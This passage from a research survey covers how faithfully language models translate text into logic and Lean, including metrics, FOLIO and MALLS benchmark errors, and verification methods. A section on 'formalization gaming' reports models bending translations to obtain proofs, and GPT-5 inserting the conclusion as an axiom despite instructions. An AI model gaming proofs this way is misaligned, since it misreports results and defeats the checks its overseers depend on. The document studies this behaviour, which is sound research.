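Suo and Emami built 372 versions of FOLIO formulas with known degrees of damage. BLEU, BERTScore and Smatch++ tended to score badly damaged formulas higher than mildly damaged ones, because a serious error such as turning "every" into "some" alters only a symbol or two, while dropping a minor condition removes a longer stretch. The severity of the damage explained 80 percent of the variation in Suo and Emami's own score and at most 17 percent for any other measure. This test favors their method somewhat, since similar edits produce both the damaged formulas and the method's forbidden statements. On 434 real translations that experts had checked, their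 score ranked a correct translation above an incorrect one about 84 percent of the time, the best result of any measure.

### A benchmark that supplies the signature

Brunello and colleagues put their recommendation into practice with two sets of sentences. One has 159 sentences from exercises in a logic textbook, which ask students to describe scenes made of cubes and other solids. These come from a corpus of students' submissions that its owners have never made public. The other set has 1,565 premises from FOLIO, and the researchers wrote a signature for each story by hand. The models face three tasks:

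- Translate: given a sentence and a signature with meanings, write a formula. Z3 checks whether it is equivalent to the reference.
- Pick the most similar: find the reference among up to eight altered copies, each with one connective, quantifier or negation changed.
- Rank: order seven formulas by closeness to the sentence. They are the reference, an equivalent rewording, three altered copies, and two forms of the reference's negation. To pass, a model must put the reference and its rewording in the top two places and the two negations in the bottom two.

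Each cell gives the score on the textbook sentences, then the score on FOLIO.

| Model | Translate | Pick the most similar | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% / 73% | 88% / 89% | 32% / 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% / 72% | 96% / 92% | 46% / 57% |
| Qwen3-30B | 85% / 74% | 98% / 94% | 57% / 66% |
| o3-mini | 94% / 80% | 100% / 95% | 89% / 82% |

Random guessing would succeed about 11 percent of the time with nine candidates, and about 0.5 percent of the time on the ranking task.

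Every model translated the textbook sentences better than the FOLIO ones, even though the textbook formulas are more complex. Almost half of the textbook formulas have at least three connectives or quantifiers, compared with 23 percent in FOLIO. Faulty reference formulas in FOLIO account for part of the gap. Memorization probably doesn't explain the high textbook scores, because the textbook set, unlike FOLIO, is not public.

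Brunello and colleagues conclude that the better models, o3-mini in particular, understand the logic of a sentence rather than merely matching patterns. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o-mini, which translated 84 percent of the textbook sentences correctly but ranked only 32 percent of the lists correctly.

The ranking task may be unfair, though, because it assumes that the negation of a sentence is further from it in meaning than any altered copy. For "Tom likes every red cat", the negation is "There is a red cat that Tom doesn't like". One permitted alteration gives "Tom likes no red cat", which many people would consider further from the original, but a model that ranked it last would fail. In line with this, all four models placed the negations correctly less often than the equivalent formulas. On the textbook sentences, Qwen3-30B placed the negations correctly 62 percent of the time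 and the equivalent formulas 91 percent of the time.

Small differences in accuracy per sentence become large differences over whole problems. If o3-mini translates 80 percent of sentences correctly, it would get all 5.3 premises of an average FOLIO problem right about 31 percent of the time. If its accuracy is really 94 percent, as on the textbook sentences, it would do so about 72 percent of the time.

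### Kinds of translation error

Translation errors fall into recognizable classes, and both people and models make them. In the table below, the examples of connective, scope, negation and predicate errors are FOLIO reference formulas that Brunello and colleagues identified as wrong. The quantifier example comes from the instructions for the people who checked MALLS, where it appears as a correct translation.

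| Error | Sentence | Wrong formula | What the formula means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connective | Some musicians love music | ∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music)) | Something is not a musician or loves music |
| Quantifier | A turtle has a shell and can swim | ∃x (Turtle(x) ∧ Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x)) | At least one turtle has a shell and can swim |
| Scope | If K neither benefits people nor is an apple, it is a red fruit (paraphrased) | ¬(Benefit(k) ∧ Apple(k)) → RedFruit(k) | K is a red fruit unless it is both beneficial and an apple |
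| Negation | Each building is tall | ∀x (Building(x) → ¬Tall(x)) | No building is tall |
| Direction | Every cat swims | ∀x (Swim(x) → Cat(x)) | Everything that swims is a cat |
| Predicate | All Olympic gold medal winners are good athletes | ∀x (OlympicGoldMedalWinner(x) → Athlete(x)) | They are athletes, good or not |

The connective error is easy to miss because the formula looks so much like the sentence. But the formula is true if anything is not a musician, so a solver can infer almost nothing from it. The usual pattern is → after "every" and ∧ after "some".

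The textbook corpus records students' wrong answers along with their right ones, and its harder sentences challenge even advanced undergraduates. A typical mistake is to read "only if" as "if", which reverses the arrow. In "F is larger or smaller than D only if it's small", a sentence modeled on the exercises, the condition after "only if" belongs after the arrow: (Larger(f, d) ∨ Smaller(f, d)) → Small(f).

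McGinness and Baumgartner sort models' errors with a program that checks whether each formula a model wrote follows from correct formulas for the same text. If it doesn't, the program reverses the arrow or flips a negation and checks again. If the changed formula follows, the change shows what was wrong with the original. They also count naming errors, such as *cats* in one formula and *cat* in another, which a program can often correct without seeing the text.

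In tests on PrOntoQA in December 2023, GPT-3.5 made about 32 logical errors and 12 naming errors per 100 problems, while GPT-4 made about one logical error and five naming errors. The counts are small and the test sentences are simple, but the results suggest that a stronger model's remaining errors come mostly from inconsistent symbols, which a supplied signature would largely prevent. The method also misses omissions, because if a model leaves out a premise, everything it did write may still follow from the correct formulas.

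### Checks that need no reference formula

Outside benchmarks, there is usually no reference formula to compare a translation with. One substitute is the round trip. A model translates a sentence into a formula, translates the formula back into English without seeing the original sentence, and then translates that English into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

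Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tried this in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. They used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with a fixed signature for each set of rules. On the first attempt, 45 to 67 percent of the rules passed, depending on the model and the set. When a rule failed, a model read all four texts and identified the first faulty step, which was then redone. With up to three such repairs, 79 to 86 percent passed.

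A pass is harder to interpret, because the comparison between the two formulas does not use the original sentence. Suppose a model translates "all nurses are trained" as ∀x (Trained(x) → Nurse(x)). A careful back-translation gives "all trained people are nurses", a careful retranslation gives the same wrong formula, and the check passes. If the last two steps worked perfectly, every first formula would pass, however wrong it was. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge the problem for errors that affect both formulas alike, such as a dropped condition, and treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful translation.

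A good formula can fail a single trial because the model makes a mistake translating it back, so passing one trial isn't strictly necessary for a translation to be good. In a small human check, one of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful, which suggests that good formulas often fail. The other three had minor faults, as did one of the 14 that had passed, but this difference in fault rates could easily be chance.

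They also had a small language model compare each original rule with its back-translation, so this check does use the source text. Pooled over all their repair methods, the model classified the back-translation as unrelated or contradictory for about 16 percent of the rules that passed and 29 percent of those that failed. Passing is therefore only modestly informative, and the small model is also unreliable at judging legal wording. Reassuringly, across both models and both sets, repair raised the number of passing rules from 258 to 378 out of 453 without increasing the share with this kind of mismatch, which stayed at 15 percent.

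#### Deriving the readings from a grammar

*FOL-Proof* describes a way to check a model's translation without using a language model as the judge. A large hand-built grammar of English produces the sentence's possible readings, and fixed rules turn each reading into a formula. Z3 then compares the model's formula with each of these. The system certifies the formula if it matches any reading. If there is no match, the system rejects the formula only if it has searched all the readings it can handle, and otherwise abstains. It therefore accepts a formula for either reading of "Every student read a book", whereas a benchmark with a single reference would mark one of them wrong.

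The same experiments tested round trips and model judges, which read a sentence and a formula and decide whether they match. The researchers made copies of correct formulas with one change each, such as a reversed implication or a swapped quantifier. Each cell gives the share of correct formulas accepted, then the share of altered formulas rejected.

| Check | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
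|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and solver (FOL-Proof) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Round trip with a solver | 90.3% / 22.0% | 94.2% / 16.0% | 0.9% / 98.8% |
| One model as judge (Qwen2.5 7B) | 80.1% / 97.8% | 94.6% / 98.4% | 98.8% / 49.9% |
| Majority of three model judges | 99.4% / 61.1% | 97.1% / 64.9% | 99.9% / 26.8% |

On ProofWriter, the round trip accepted 90 percent of the right formulas and 78 percent of the wrong ones, as one would expect if the models could restate a short formula accurately whether or not it was right. The same researchers wrote LongFaithCheck, a set of long sentences with seven to ten predicates each, to be difficult. On that set, the small models almost never got a formula back unchanged, so the check rejected nearly everything.

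On long sentences, the judges had the opposite weakness and accepted almost every translation. A majority vote made this worse because the two other models were more lenient than Qwen. All three judges were small models with roughly four to seven billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the best current models would judge translations.

FOL-Proof's perfect scores also need qualification. On ProofWriter it abstained on 22 percent of the correct reference formulas, so the 100 percent apparently covers only sentences that its grammar and rules can handle. The researchers wrote a separate set of translation rules for each benchmark, with a language model's help, and tested the rules on cases from that benchmark. All the benchmarks use artificial, tightly controlled English, and FOL-Proof would probably abstain far more often on newspaper prose, or even on FOLIO's sentences.

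On formulas that models had written, FOL-Proof agreed with the references at least 99.7 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements came from readings that are grammatically possible but that few speakers would intend. For instance, it certified "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P".

When the researchers let a reasoning program answer only if FOL-Proof had certified every premise and the question, all its answers were correct. But abstentions compound across the statements in a problem, as errors do, so the program answered only 25.5 percent of the problems in ProofWriter, 56.7 percent of those in PrOntoQA and 70.2 percent of those in RuleTaker, a similar collection of rule-based puzzles.

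### Mathematics in Lean

Mathematicians who use the proof assistant Lean face the same problem. Before anyone can prove a statement in Lean, it must pass a type check, which confirms that its parts fit together and that it doesn't, for example, add a number to a set. *SemantEq* (2026) notes that passing shows only that a statement is well formed. The share of statements that type-check therefore corresponds to the execution rate in logic puzzles.

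Lean's conventions can change a statement's meaning in ways that are hard to spot. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. A theorem about a difference can look exactly like the textbook version and pass the type check, but be false whenever the second number is larger. In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) call these implementation errors and distinguish them from semantic errors, such as a wrong quantifier or operator, and constraint errors, such as a missing condition on a variable. They define 28 error categories in total.

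A statement can type-check and still mean the wrong thing, or it can express the right idea and fail the type check because of a slip in notation. Lean's error messages help fix the notation but can't reveal a wrong meaning, so a rising type-check rate doesn't by itself show that translations are becoming more faithful. Similarly, with Logic-LM's repair step, more formulas ran but accuracy barely changed.

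A mistranslated logic puzzle may be caught because the solver's answer can differ from the labeled one, but a theorem to be proved has no labeled answer to check against. If the mistranslated theorem is easy to prove, the proof succeeds and the error goes unnoticed. If it is false, no proof exists, and the failure looks like a weakness of the prover.

When a reference statement exists, equivalence to it is still the natural measure of a translation. *ProofBridge* (2025) tests for equivalence by trying to prove in Lean that the translation holds if and only if the reference does. A successful proof establishes equivalence, but the attempt can also fail on equivalent statements if the proof is hard to find. Wang and colleagues therefore describe such tests as precise but prone to missing correct translations.

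Without a reference, researchers mostly rely on model judges, and results are available for larger models. Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 insert errors of each kind into 17,825 correct pairs of informal and formal statements. Of the altered statements, they kept only those that still type-checked. About three-quarters of the statements in the resulting test are wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would be about 75 percent accurate. Accuracy alone is therefore misleading, but the published precision and recall can be used to calculate how often a judge accepts wrong statements and how often it rejects correct ones. The figures in the right-hand column come from that calculation.

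| Judge | Wrong statements rejected | Correct statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.8% | about 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.9% | about 43% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 81.2% | about 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.5% | about 78% |
| FormalRx-8B | 83.6% | about 82% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected nearly every statement but still had an F1 score (a common summary of precision and recall) of 0.858, close to the best score of 0.881. FormalRx-8B, a small model, has an advantage here because Wang and colleagues trained it on the same kind of inserted errors. Its lead is clearest in naming the kind of error, where it was right 64 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

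Errors that arise naturally are harder to catch. ConsistencyCheck is a set of statements from two mathematics benchmarks in which experts marked the mistranslations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found only 49 percent of the mistranslations, but 92 percent of the statements it rejected were mistranslated. GPT-5.2 found 87 percent and FormalRx-8B found 65 percent, but only 55 percent of the statements each rejected were mistranslated.

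## Can a wrong translation still produce the right answer?

A right answer does not prove that the formulas are faithful. In the nurse example, reversing the rule still gave the right answer to the question about Ben, because the correct label was Uncertain. A model could even leave out the whole text and still be right whenever the correct label is Uncertain, which is about a third of the time on FOLIO.

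Two mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose the premises are that no nurse is late and that Ana is a nurse, and the conclusion to test is that Ana is not late. A model that drops the negation both times writes ∀x (Nurse(x) → Late(x)) for the rule and Late(ana) for the conclusion. The solver proves Late(ana) and returns True, which is the right label even though both formulas mean the opposite of the sentences they translate.

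A model sometimes lists the conclusion, such as Trained(ana), as a premise. The solver then proves it in one step, whether or not the text supports it.

Contradictory premises can also produce a right answer by luck. In Canoğlu and Qara's experiment, Prover9 changed 378 answers from Uncertain to True or False, and in 69 of these cases the formulas contradicted one another. The program tested the conclusion before its negation, so all 69 answers became True. That was the correct label in 28 cases, or 41 percent.

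Nearly all of the 69 cases came from ProverQA, a dataset of generated texts that need long chains of inference. One of its rules covers everyone who "either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults", meaning one or the other but not both. GPT-5 Nano translated this as an inclusive "or", which also covers people who do both. The rule then applied to Michelle and contradicted another premise about her. From that contradiction, Prover9 derived that Michelle is creative, when the correct label was False. Refusing to answer from contradictory formulas would have prevented such errors, but it would also have lowered accuracy on ProverQA by 1.5 points, because so many of the answers derived from contradictions were correct.

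Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, call a translation verdict-preserving but unfaithful if it runs and gives the same solver verdict as the reference formulas but is not equivalent to them. Of 950 model-written translations of 197 problems, 260 fitted this description. The verdict was only whether the formulas can all be true together. This was the case for all 950 translations and all their references, so agreement on the verdict meant very little. Some of the 260 may also be acceptable translations. A panel of three Claude models reviewed 70 non-equivalent translations and accepted about half as faithful. In some cases the reference had left out a condition stated in the text.

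### From accuracy to the share of faithful translations

Lucky answers make accuracy an overestimate of how well a model translates. Let F be the share of problems whose whole translation is faithful, and let g be the rate at which unfaithful translations get the right label anyway. If every faithful translation gives the right label, accuracy is

A = F + (1 − F) × g.

Solving for F gives

F = (A − g) / (1 − g).

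For example, suppose a model translates 70 of 100 problems faithfully and g is 1/3. The 30 unfaithful translations produce 10 right answers, so accuracy is 80 percent. The table gives F for several values of A and g:

| Accuracy | g = 0 | g = 1/3 | g = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The share of unfaithful translations, 1 − F, equals the error rate divided by 1 − g, where g is the chance that an unfaithful translation still produces the right answer. When g is 1/2, there are twice as many unfaithful translations as wrong answers. The gap between the two is small for a system that is nearly always right, but it grows with the error rate.

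A faithful translation can still be marked wrong if the benchmark's label is wrong, the text leaves out a fact that the proof needs, or the solver runs out of time. If faithful translations give the labeled answer at rate h and unfaithful ones do so at rate g, then the share of translations that are faithful is F = (A − g) / (h − g), where A is the overall accuracy. With g = 1/3 and an accuracy of 80 percent, F is about 0.76 if h = 0.95, compared with 0.70 if faithful translations always succeed.

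The accuracy must also come from the solver alone, without a chain-of-thought fallback. If A is executed accuracy, F is the share of faithful translations among those that ran. The value of g is an average for one model on one dataset. It depends on the mistakes the model makes and on how common each label is, so a value measured on FOLIO doesn't necessarily hold for ProofWriter.

### Estimating the rate of lucky answers

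Random guessing would make g equal to 1/3 with three equally common labels and 1/2 with two. Unfaithful translations are not random guesses, so g has to be measured.

The direct way to measure how often wrong translations produce right answers is to sample translations whether or not their answers were right, have people judge which are faithful, and count the right answers among the unfaithful ones. An error analysis that covers only wrong answers misses these cases.

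An easier way to estimate g is to damage reference formulas on purpose and count how many labels are still right. In the first section's table of nurse translations, for example, three faulty translations and two questions give six labels, and three are still right, so g is 1/2. Singh and colleagues make such edits automatically, for instance by flipping a comparison or reversing an implication. They keep an edit if the formulas still run, return the same verdict and are no longer equivalent to the original. Among the edits that run and change the meaning, the share that keeps the verdict would be an estimate of g, if the edits resemble real mistakes and the verdict is the label the test scores.

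The LINC results for GPT-4 on FOLIO can be used to estimate g, the share of unfaithful translations that still produce the right label. About 115 of the 182 problems were labeled True or False, and the solver answered Uncertain on 41 of these, which suggests that the translation had lost something. If GPT-4 lost information equally often on the 67 problems labeled Uncertain, about 24 of those translations were also unfaithful, but the solver's answer was still correct. Adding the five wrong True or False answers gives about 70 unfaithful translations, 24 of them with the right label, so g is about 0.34. The solver's answer was correct for 74 percent of the translations that ran, but only about 61 percent of them would have been faithful. The estimate is crude because some of the 41 failures may come from faulty labels or from facts missing in the text.

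Results in *FOL-Proof* also point to a high g. Three small models translated single sentences from ProofWriter, RuleTaker and PrOntoQA, and 66 to 74 percent of their formulas matched the reference. A problem contains many sentences, so the models should have translated few whole problems without error. Yet when the best model's formulas all compiled, 87 to 99 percent of the answers were right. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the first pools all three models and includes malformed formulas. The tests also had only two labels, which makes it more likely that a wrong translation gives the right answer by chance.

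Asking several questions about each text lowers g. A translation with a one-in-two chance of passing each question would pass three only one time in eight if lucky answers were independent. But the same error can produce lucky answers repeatedly, as the reversed nurse rule does on any number of questions like the one about Ben. The questions therefore need to include conclusions that are True or False, whose proofs together use all the premises.

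### Do models bend the translation to get a proof?

A model that writes both the formulas and the proof could choose formulas that make the proof easy. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, call this formalization gaming. Their definition covers any unfaithful translation, deliberate or not, that lets a proof succeed when a faithful translation would not.

They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a set of yes-or-no questions that need three to five steps of inference. The models worked in Lean 4, writing the premises as axioms, the conclusion as a theorem, and then a proof. Lean checks every step of a proof but accepts whatever axioms it receives. If the code failed to compile, the model saw the error message and tried again, with up to three attempts. Kim and colleagues ran each of four designs three times:

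- Baseline: the model writes everything in one pass and chooses its own answer.
- Directed: the model works in one pass but must prove a given answer or report failure. Each problem runs twice, once for True and once for False.
- Nudged: the same as directed, plus a hint that a literal translation may not be enough. The prompt also omits the example of a model reporting failure.
- Two-stage: the model first writes the axioms and the theorem without a proof. A second call receives these and the original text, and must supply the proof without changing the axioms.

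The one-pass designs showed no systematic gaming. When the models chose their own answers, 94 to 98 percent of their True and False answers were right. When they had to prove a given answer, they reported failure in 40 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the model, the dataset and the prompt. In a few problems a model proved both the conclusion and its negation, but on FOLIO this was mostly because the benchmark's premises contradicted each other.

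Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, examined 124 wrong True or False answers from the one-pass designs and rated the formulas faithful in 95 of them (77 percent). But if the axioms are faithful and Lean accepts the proof, the answer follows from the text. In each of these cases, either the benchmark is wrong, the model reported an answer that its proof did not support, or the judge missed a translation error. The 95 cases are therefore weak evidence that the models translate well.

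Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's classifications by hand and found six in which it had missed an unfaithful formula, as well as some false alarms. In one FOLIO problem, the conclusion concerned a design by Max, but DeepSeek-R1 translated it as a design that Max adores. The judge did not catch this, even though the reinterpretation appeared in the model's reasoning trace.

The hint seemed to have some effect. Among the wrong answers the judge examined, 17 of 49 from the nudged design used unfaithful formulas, compared with 12 of 75 from the other two designs. Most of the 29 unfaithful cases were not blatant. The most common fault, found in 11 cases, was adding a piece of general knowledge, and only two cases included the conclusion as an axiom.

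Successful gaming would produce right answers, so it also wouldn't show up among the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues sampled some right answers too, but they don't report how often those had unfaithful translations, so we can't calculate g from the study. In their data on Multi-LogiEval problems where a model in the directed design had proved both answers, however, the judge found unfaithful formulas in 7 of 29 proofs of the correct answer. These problems were unusually troublesome, so the rate is probably lower elsewhere.

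### What changed with two stages

Separating translation from proof ought to make gaming harder, because the model has to commit to its formulas before it tries to prove anything. Instead, accuracy fell to between 59 and 76 percent, and the second call often broke its instructions. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. The judge examined 105 of these cases:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
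| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| General knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| An axiom that contradicts the others | 12 |
| Some other unfaithful change | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two runs. When it gave wrong answers, the fault was usually in the translation from the first stage.

FOLIO problem 177 shows the difference. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic Games. The correct label is True, but a proof needs a rule that connects winning in a place with winning at an event held there.

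| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | WonMostMedalsInLocation(us, tokyo) | wonMostMedals(us, lastOlympic) |
| Conclusion | WonMostMedalsInEvent(us, lastOlympics) | wonMostMedals(us, lastOlympic) |
| Second stage | Adds the conclusion as an axiom | Changes nothing, since premise and conclusion are identical |
| Answer | Uncertain | True |

GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully but could not prove the conclusion from it. It then added the conclusion as an axiom and got a proof that Lean accepted, but still answered Uncertain because it did not treat the added axiom as legitimate. DeepSeek-R1 added the Olympics to its translation of the premise, even though it wrote in its trace that reading the premise as a statement about the event "would make the theorem trivial". Scoring by the final answer marks GPT-5 wrong and DeepSeek-R1 right. Comparing the two stages reveals GPT-5's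 extra axiom but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, which the judge also missed.

DeepSeek-R1 took "in Tokyo" to mean "at the Tokyo Games" while translating, so no proof checker could examine that inference. Calling its formula unfaithful is a little harsh, since most readers would infer the same thing, but this is exactly the inference that the problem tests. It isn't trivial, because Tokyo has hosted the summer Games twice.

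Splitting translation and proof into two calls changed where the unfaithfulness occurred because the model could no longer revise its translation. In one pass, a model that finds a gap in its proof can go back and choose better predicates, or it can answer Uncertain. In the two-stage design, the first call fixes the predicates before anyone knows which connections the proof will need. The second call can't change the translation, so it can only give up or add the missing connection as an axiom. It also still sees the original text, which may make the conclusion look obviously true. The number of attempts supports this explanation. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not in others, it averaged 2.06 attempts in the runs with added axioms and 1.31 in the rest.

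The prompts may also have contributed. The baseline prompt includes an example whose correct answer is Uncertain, whereas the only example in the second-stage prompt is a successful proof. The study tested only two models and one version of the two-stage design, so its results can't separate the effect of splitting the work from the effect of the instructions. They do show that a model can still edit the axioms when asked not to.

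### Designs that prevent the model from adding premises

Logic-LM and LINC avoid GPT-5's form of unfaithfulness because a solver cannot add axioms. Given GPT-5's original formulas for problem 177, a solver would return Uncertain, but it would still return True for DeepSeek-R1's formulas, as Lean did. A solver also doesn't help when a model hardcodes the answer into the program, as in the cases that Amonkar and colleagues found.

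A stricter design also limits what the model may write. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) fixes the rules in advance and rejects any stated fact whose predicate appears in the "then" part of a rule. In the nurse example, the rule concludes that somebody is trained, so the model may state Nurse(ana) but not Trained(ana). The only way to reach Trained(ana) is to apply the rule. This provably keeps the conclusion out of the premises, as long as some rule concludes it. In problem 177, it would work only if somebody had already defined separate predicates for places and events, and a rule connecting them.

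The restriction can exclude facts that a text states outright, such as "Ben is trained", because a rule could also establish them. It also leaves the permitted facts unchecked, so a model that wrongly writes Nurse(ben) still gets a valid proof that Ben is trained. Li and colleagues therefore have a model compare the facts with the source again. On a dataset about contracts, this removed a quarter of the wrong answers that DeepSeek had given twice in a row, but the system also answered fewer questions.

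In mathematics, a program can detect extra axioms more easily because everyone agrees in advance on which ones a proof may use. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a large Lean proof, written entirely by AI agents, of a theorem behind a famous result in quantum complexity theory. An automatic audit confirmed that the main theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. People still had to read the theorem and all its definitions, because an audit of axioms can't establish that the formal statement matches the one in the original paper. Such an audit is even less useful for a logic puzzle, because the premises are themselves axioms and a program given only the formulas can't distinguish a stated premise from an invented one.

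Hiding the conclusion until the model has translated the premises would stop it from fitting the premises to the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 would then have been less likely to add the Olympics when translating a sentence about Tokyo. But the premises and the conclusion would also be more likely to use unconnected predicates, as GPT-5's did, and the solver would return Uncertain for more of the correct conclusions.

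## How much of the measured error belongs to the benchmark or to what the text leaves unsaid?

A model can lose points without making a mistake if the benchmark's formula is wrong, the sentence has two meanings, or the answer depends on something the text never states. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) measures how common these problems are in two widely used collections.

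Two reviewers with mathematical training, a PhD student and a research fellow, checked FOLIO's validation set and the first 100 items of the MALLS test set, which its creators had described as human-checked. Each reviewer examined half the items and then went over the other's half. They disagreed about whether a formula was correct on 9.1 percent of FOLIO items and 7 percent of MALLS items, and settled these cases by discussion. For comparison, they included sentences from the private textbook corpus described earlier, whose formulas instructors had already validated.

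| | FOLIO | MALLS | Textbook corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 275 | 100 | 213 |
| Wrong formula | 42.5% | 42% | 0% |
| of which invalid syntax | 10.5% | 3% | 0% |
| of which valid but wrong in meaning | 32.0% | 39% | 0% |
| Ambiguous text | 17.8% | 51% | 8.4% |
| Ambiguous text and wrong formula | 13.5% | 19% | 0% |

In one MALLS item, the sentence means that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but the formula means that every relaxing vacation includes them, which reverses the rule. In a FOLIO story about a school club, the formulas use both *bonnie* and *bonne* for the same person, so a solver treats her as two people.

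The 42.5 percent for FOLIO is an error rate per item, not per sentence. The 275 items consist of 202 single conclusions and 73 whole stories of about six sentences each, and one bad formula makes a story count as wrong. If every wrong item contained exactly one bad formula, about 18 percent of the roughly 640 sentences would have a bad formula. The true rate per sentence must be higher, because some stories, including the one about the school club, contain several errors.

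### What the corrections did to the scores

Brunello and colleagues then gave three models each text along with a signature, and compared the models' formulas with both the original and the corrected references. They counted a formula as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference.

| Model | FOLIO, original → corrected | MALLS, original → corrected | Share of apparent FOLIO errors that disappeared |
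|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% → 74.2% | 66.0% → 86.0% | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% → 61.5% | 49.0% → 68.0% | 25% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5% → 58.5% | 52.1% → 68.0% | 21% |

Nearly half of Gemma's apparent errors on FOLIO were due to the benchmark, compared with a fifth to a quarter for the other two models.

The strongest model gained most because only a correct translation can benefit when someone corrects the reference. Let w be the share of items with a wrong reference. On those items, let a be the model's accuracy against the corrected formulas and m the rate at which it had matched the wrong ones. If nothing else changes, then

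gain = w × (a − m).

Correcting FOLIO's faulty reference formulas would add the full 42.5 points to the score of a perfect translator that never matched a wrong formula, and nothing to the score of a model that got all of those items wrong anyway. The published gains are about 55% of that maximum for Gemma, 31% for GPT-4o-mini and 26% for Qwen. The faulty references had also hidden most of Gemma's lead over Qwen, which grew from 3.4 points to 15.7 after the correction.

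A small omission in a reference formula can cause a more complete translation to be counted as an error. In the earlier benchmark by Brunello and colleagues, one sentence says that William Dickinson attended Westminster school and then the University of Edinburgh. The FOLIO reference formula states that Westminster is a high school but omits that Edinburgh is a university. o3-mini included both facts, so its formula was not equivalent to the reference and was counted as an error.

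The gains may slightly overstate the effect of the wrong formulas, because the reviewers also cleaned up the signatures. On MALLS, Gemma matched 66 of the original formulas, but only 58 were correct, so it must have reproduced at least eight wrong ones. The original signatures may explain some of these matches. MALLS often packs a whole clause into one predicate, such as *WorksInNewsIndustryAndReportsOnEvents*, and a model that has to use this predicate can hardly avoid reproducing the benchmark's formula. The reviewers split such predicates into their parts, which changed the task as well as the answer key.

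### Wrong labels matter in a different way

Most of the solver-based tests in the earlier sections, including Logic-LM and LINC, compare the solver's answer with FOLIO's label and don't use the reference formulas, so among FOLIO's errors, only the wrong labels affect their scores. When Brunello and colleagues ran Z3 on FOLIO's own formulas, its answer differed from the published label 18 percent of the time. Wrong formulas caused most of these mismatches. In about 2 percent of cases, the label was right only if the reader assumed a fact the text didn't state. The reviewers corrected the labels of 17 of the 202 conclusions, or 8.4 percent.

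A solver given perfect translations would therefore agree with the original labels only about 90 percent of the time. The mismatches affect the control described earlier more strongly. In that control, a solver runs on the reference formulas and should get every problem right, but on FOLIO it fails on almost one in five.

Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, checked the same split with another theorem prover, Vampire, and got similar results for the formulas but very different ones for the labels. Of 203 problems, 154 gave the published label without repair, 10 did so after automatic repair, and 39 remained problematic. In the training set, 30.4 percent remained problematic. They report possible label errors in only 1.5 percent of the validation problems, but their method probably misses many. It assumes the published label is correct and has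 a language model revise the formulas until they produce it, so the model could even replace a faithful formula with an unfaithful one to reach a wrong label.

On the cleaned version of the set, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86.7 percent when it wrote code for Z3 and 73.9 percent with chain of thought. If the count of 17 wrong labels is right and most of them are still in the cleaned set, the Z3 score is close to the highest score we could expect from a faithful system.

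Errors also appear outside the validation set. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study that checks models' prose reasoning with a theorem prover, lists seven suspect problems in FOLIO's training set, including one where a wrong formula may have caused a wrong label.

### Sentences with more than one correct formula

Ambiguity remains after the references are corrected. Brunello and colleagues call a sentence ambiguous if several non-equivalent formulas are defensible translations of it with the same signature. They found six recurring kinds of ambiguity and chose a default reading for each, which they used unless the context pointed to another.

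| Sentence | Default reading | Other reading |
|---|---|---|
| Some pets are not mammals | At least one pet is not a mammal | At least two are not |
| Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds | Each is one or the other, not both | A pet could be both |
| Machine learning algorithms can be categorized as supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning (shortened) | The categories may overlap | No algorithm belongs to two categories |
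| An organization is non-profit if it has a charitable mission (shortened) | A charitable mission is enough | It is enough, and every non-profit has one |
| The cube is red | There is a red cube | There is exactly one cube, and it is red |
| A child has a mother | Every child has a mother | A particular child has a mother |

When a sentence is ambiguous, a model that picks a different reading from the reference is marked wrong, even after the references have been corrected. According to the published percentages, Gemma matched the corrected references for 82.7 percent of the unambiguous FOLIO items but only about 35 percent of the 49 ambiguous ones. Ambiguity does not explain the whole gap, because longer stories are harder to translate and also more likely to contain an ambiguous sentence.

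The choice of reading can also change the label. If an organization has no charitable mission, someone who reads the sentence about non-profits as a definition will conclude that the organization is not non-profit. With the default formula, the solver returns Uncertain, because an organization might qualify in some other way.

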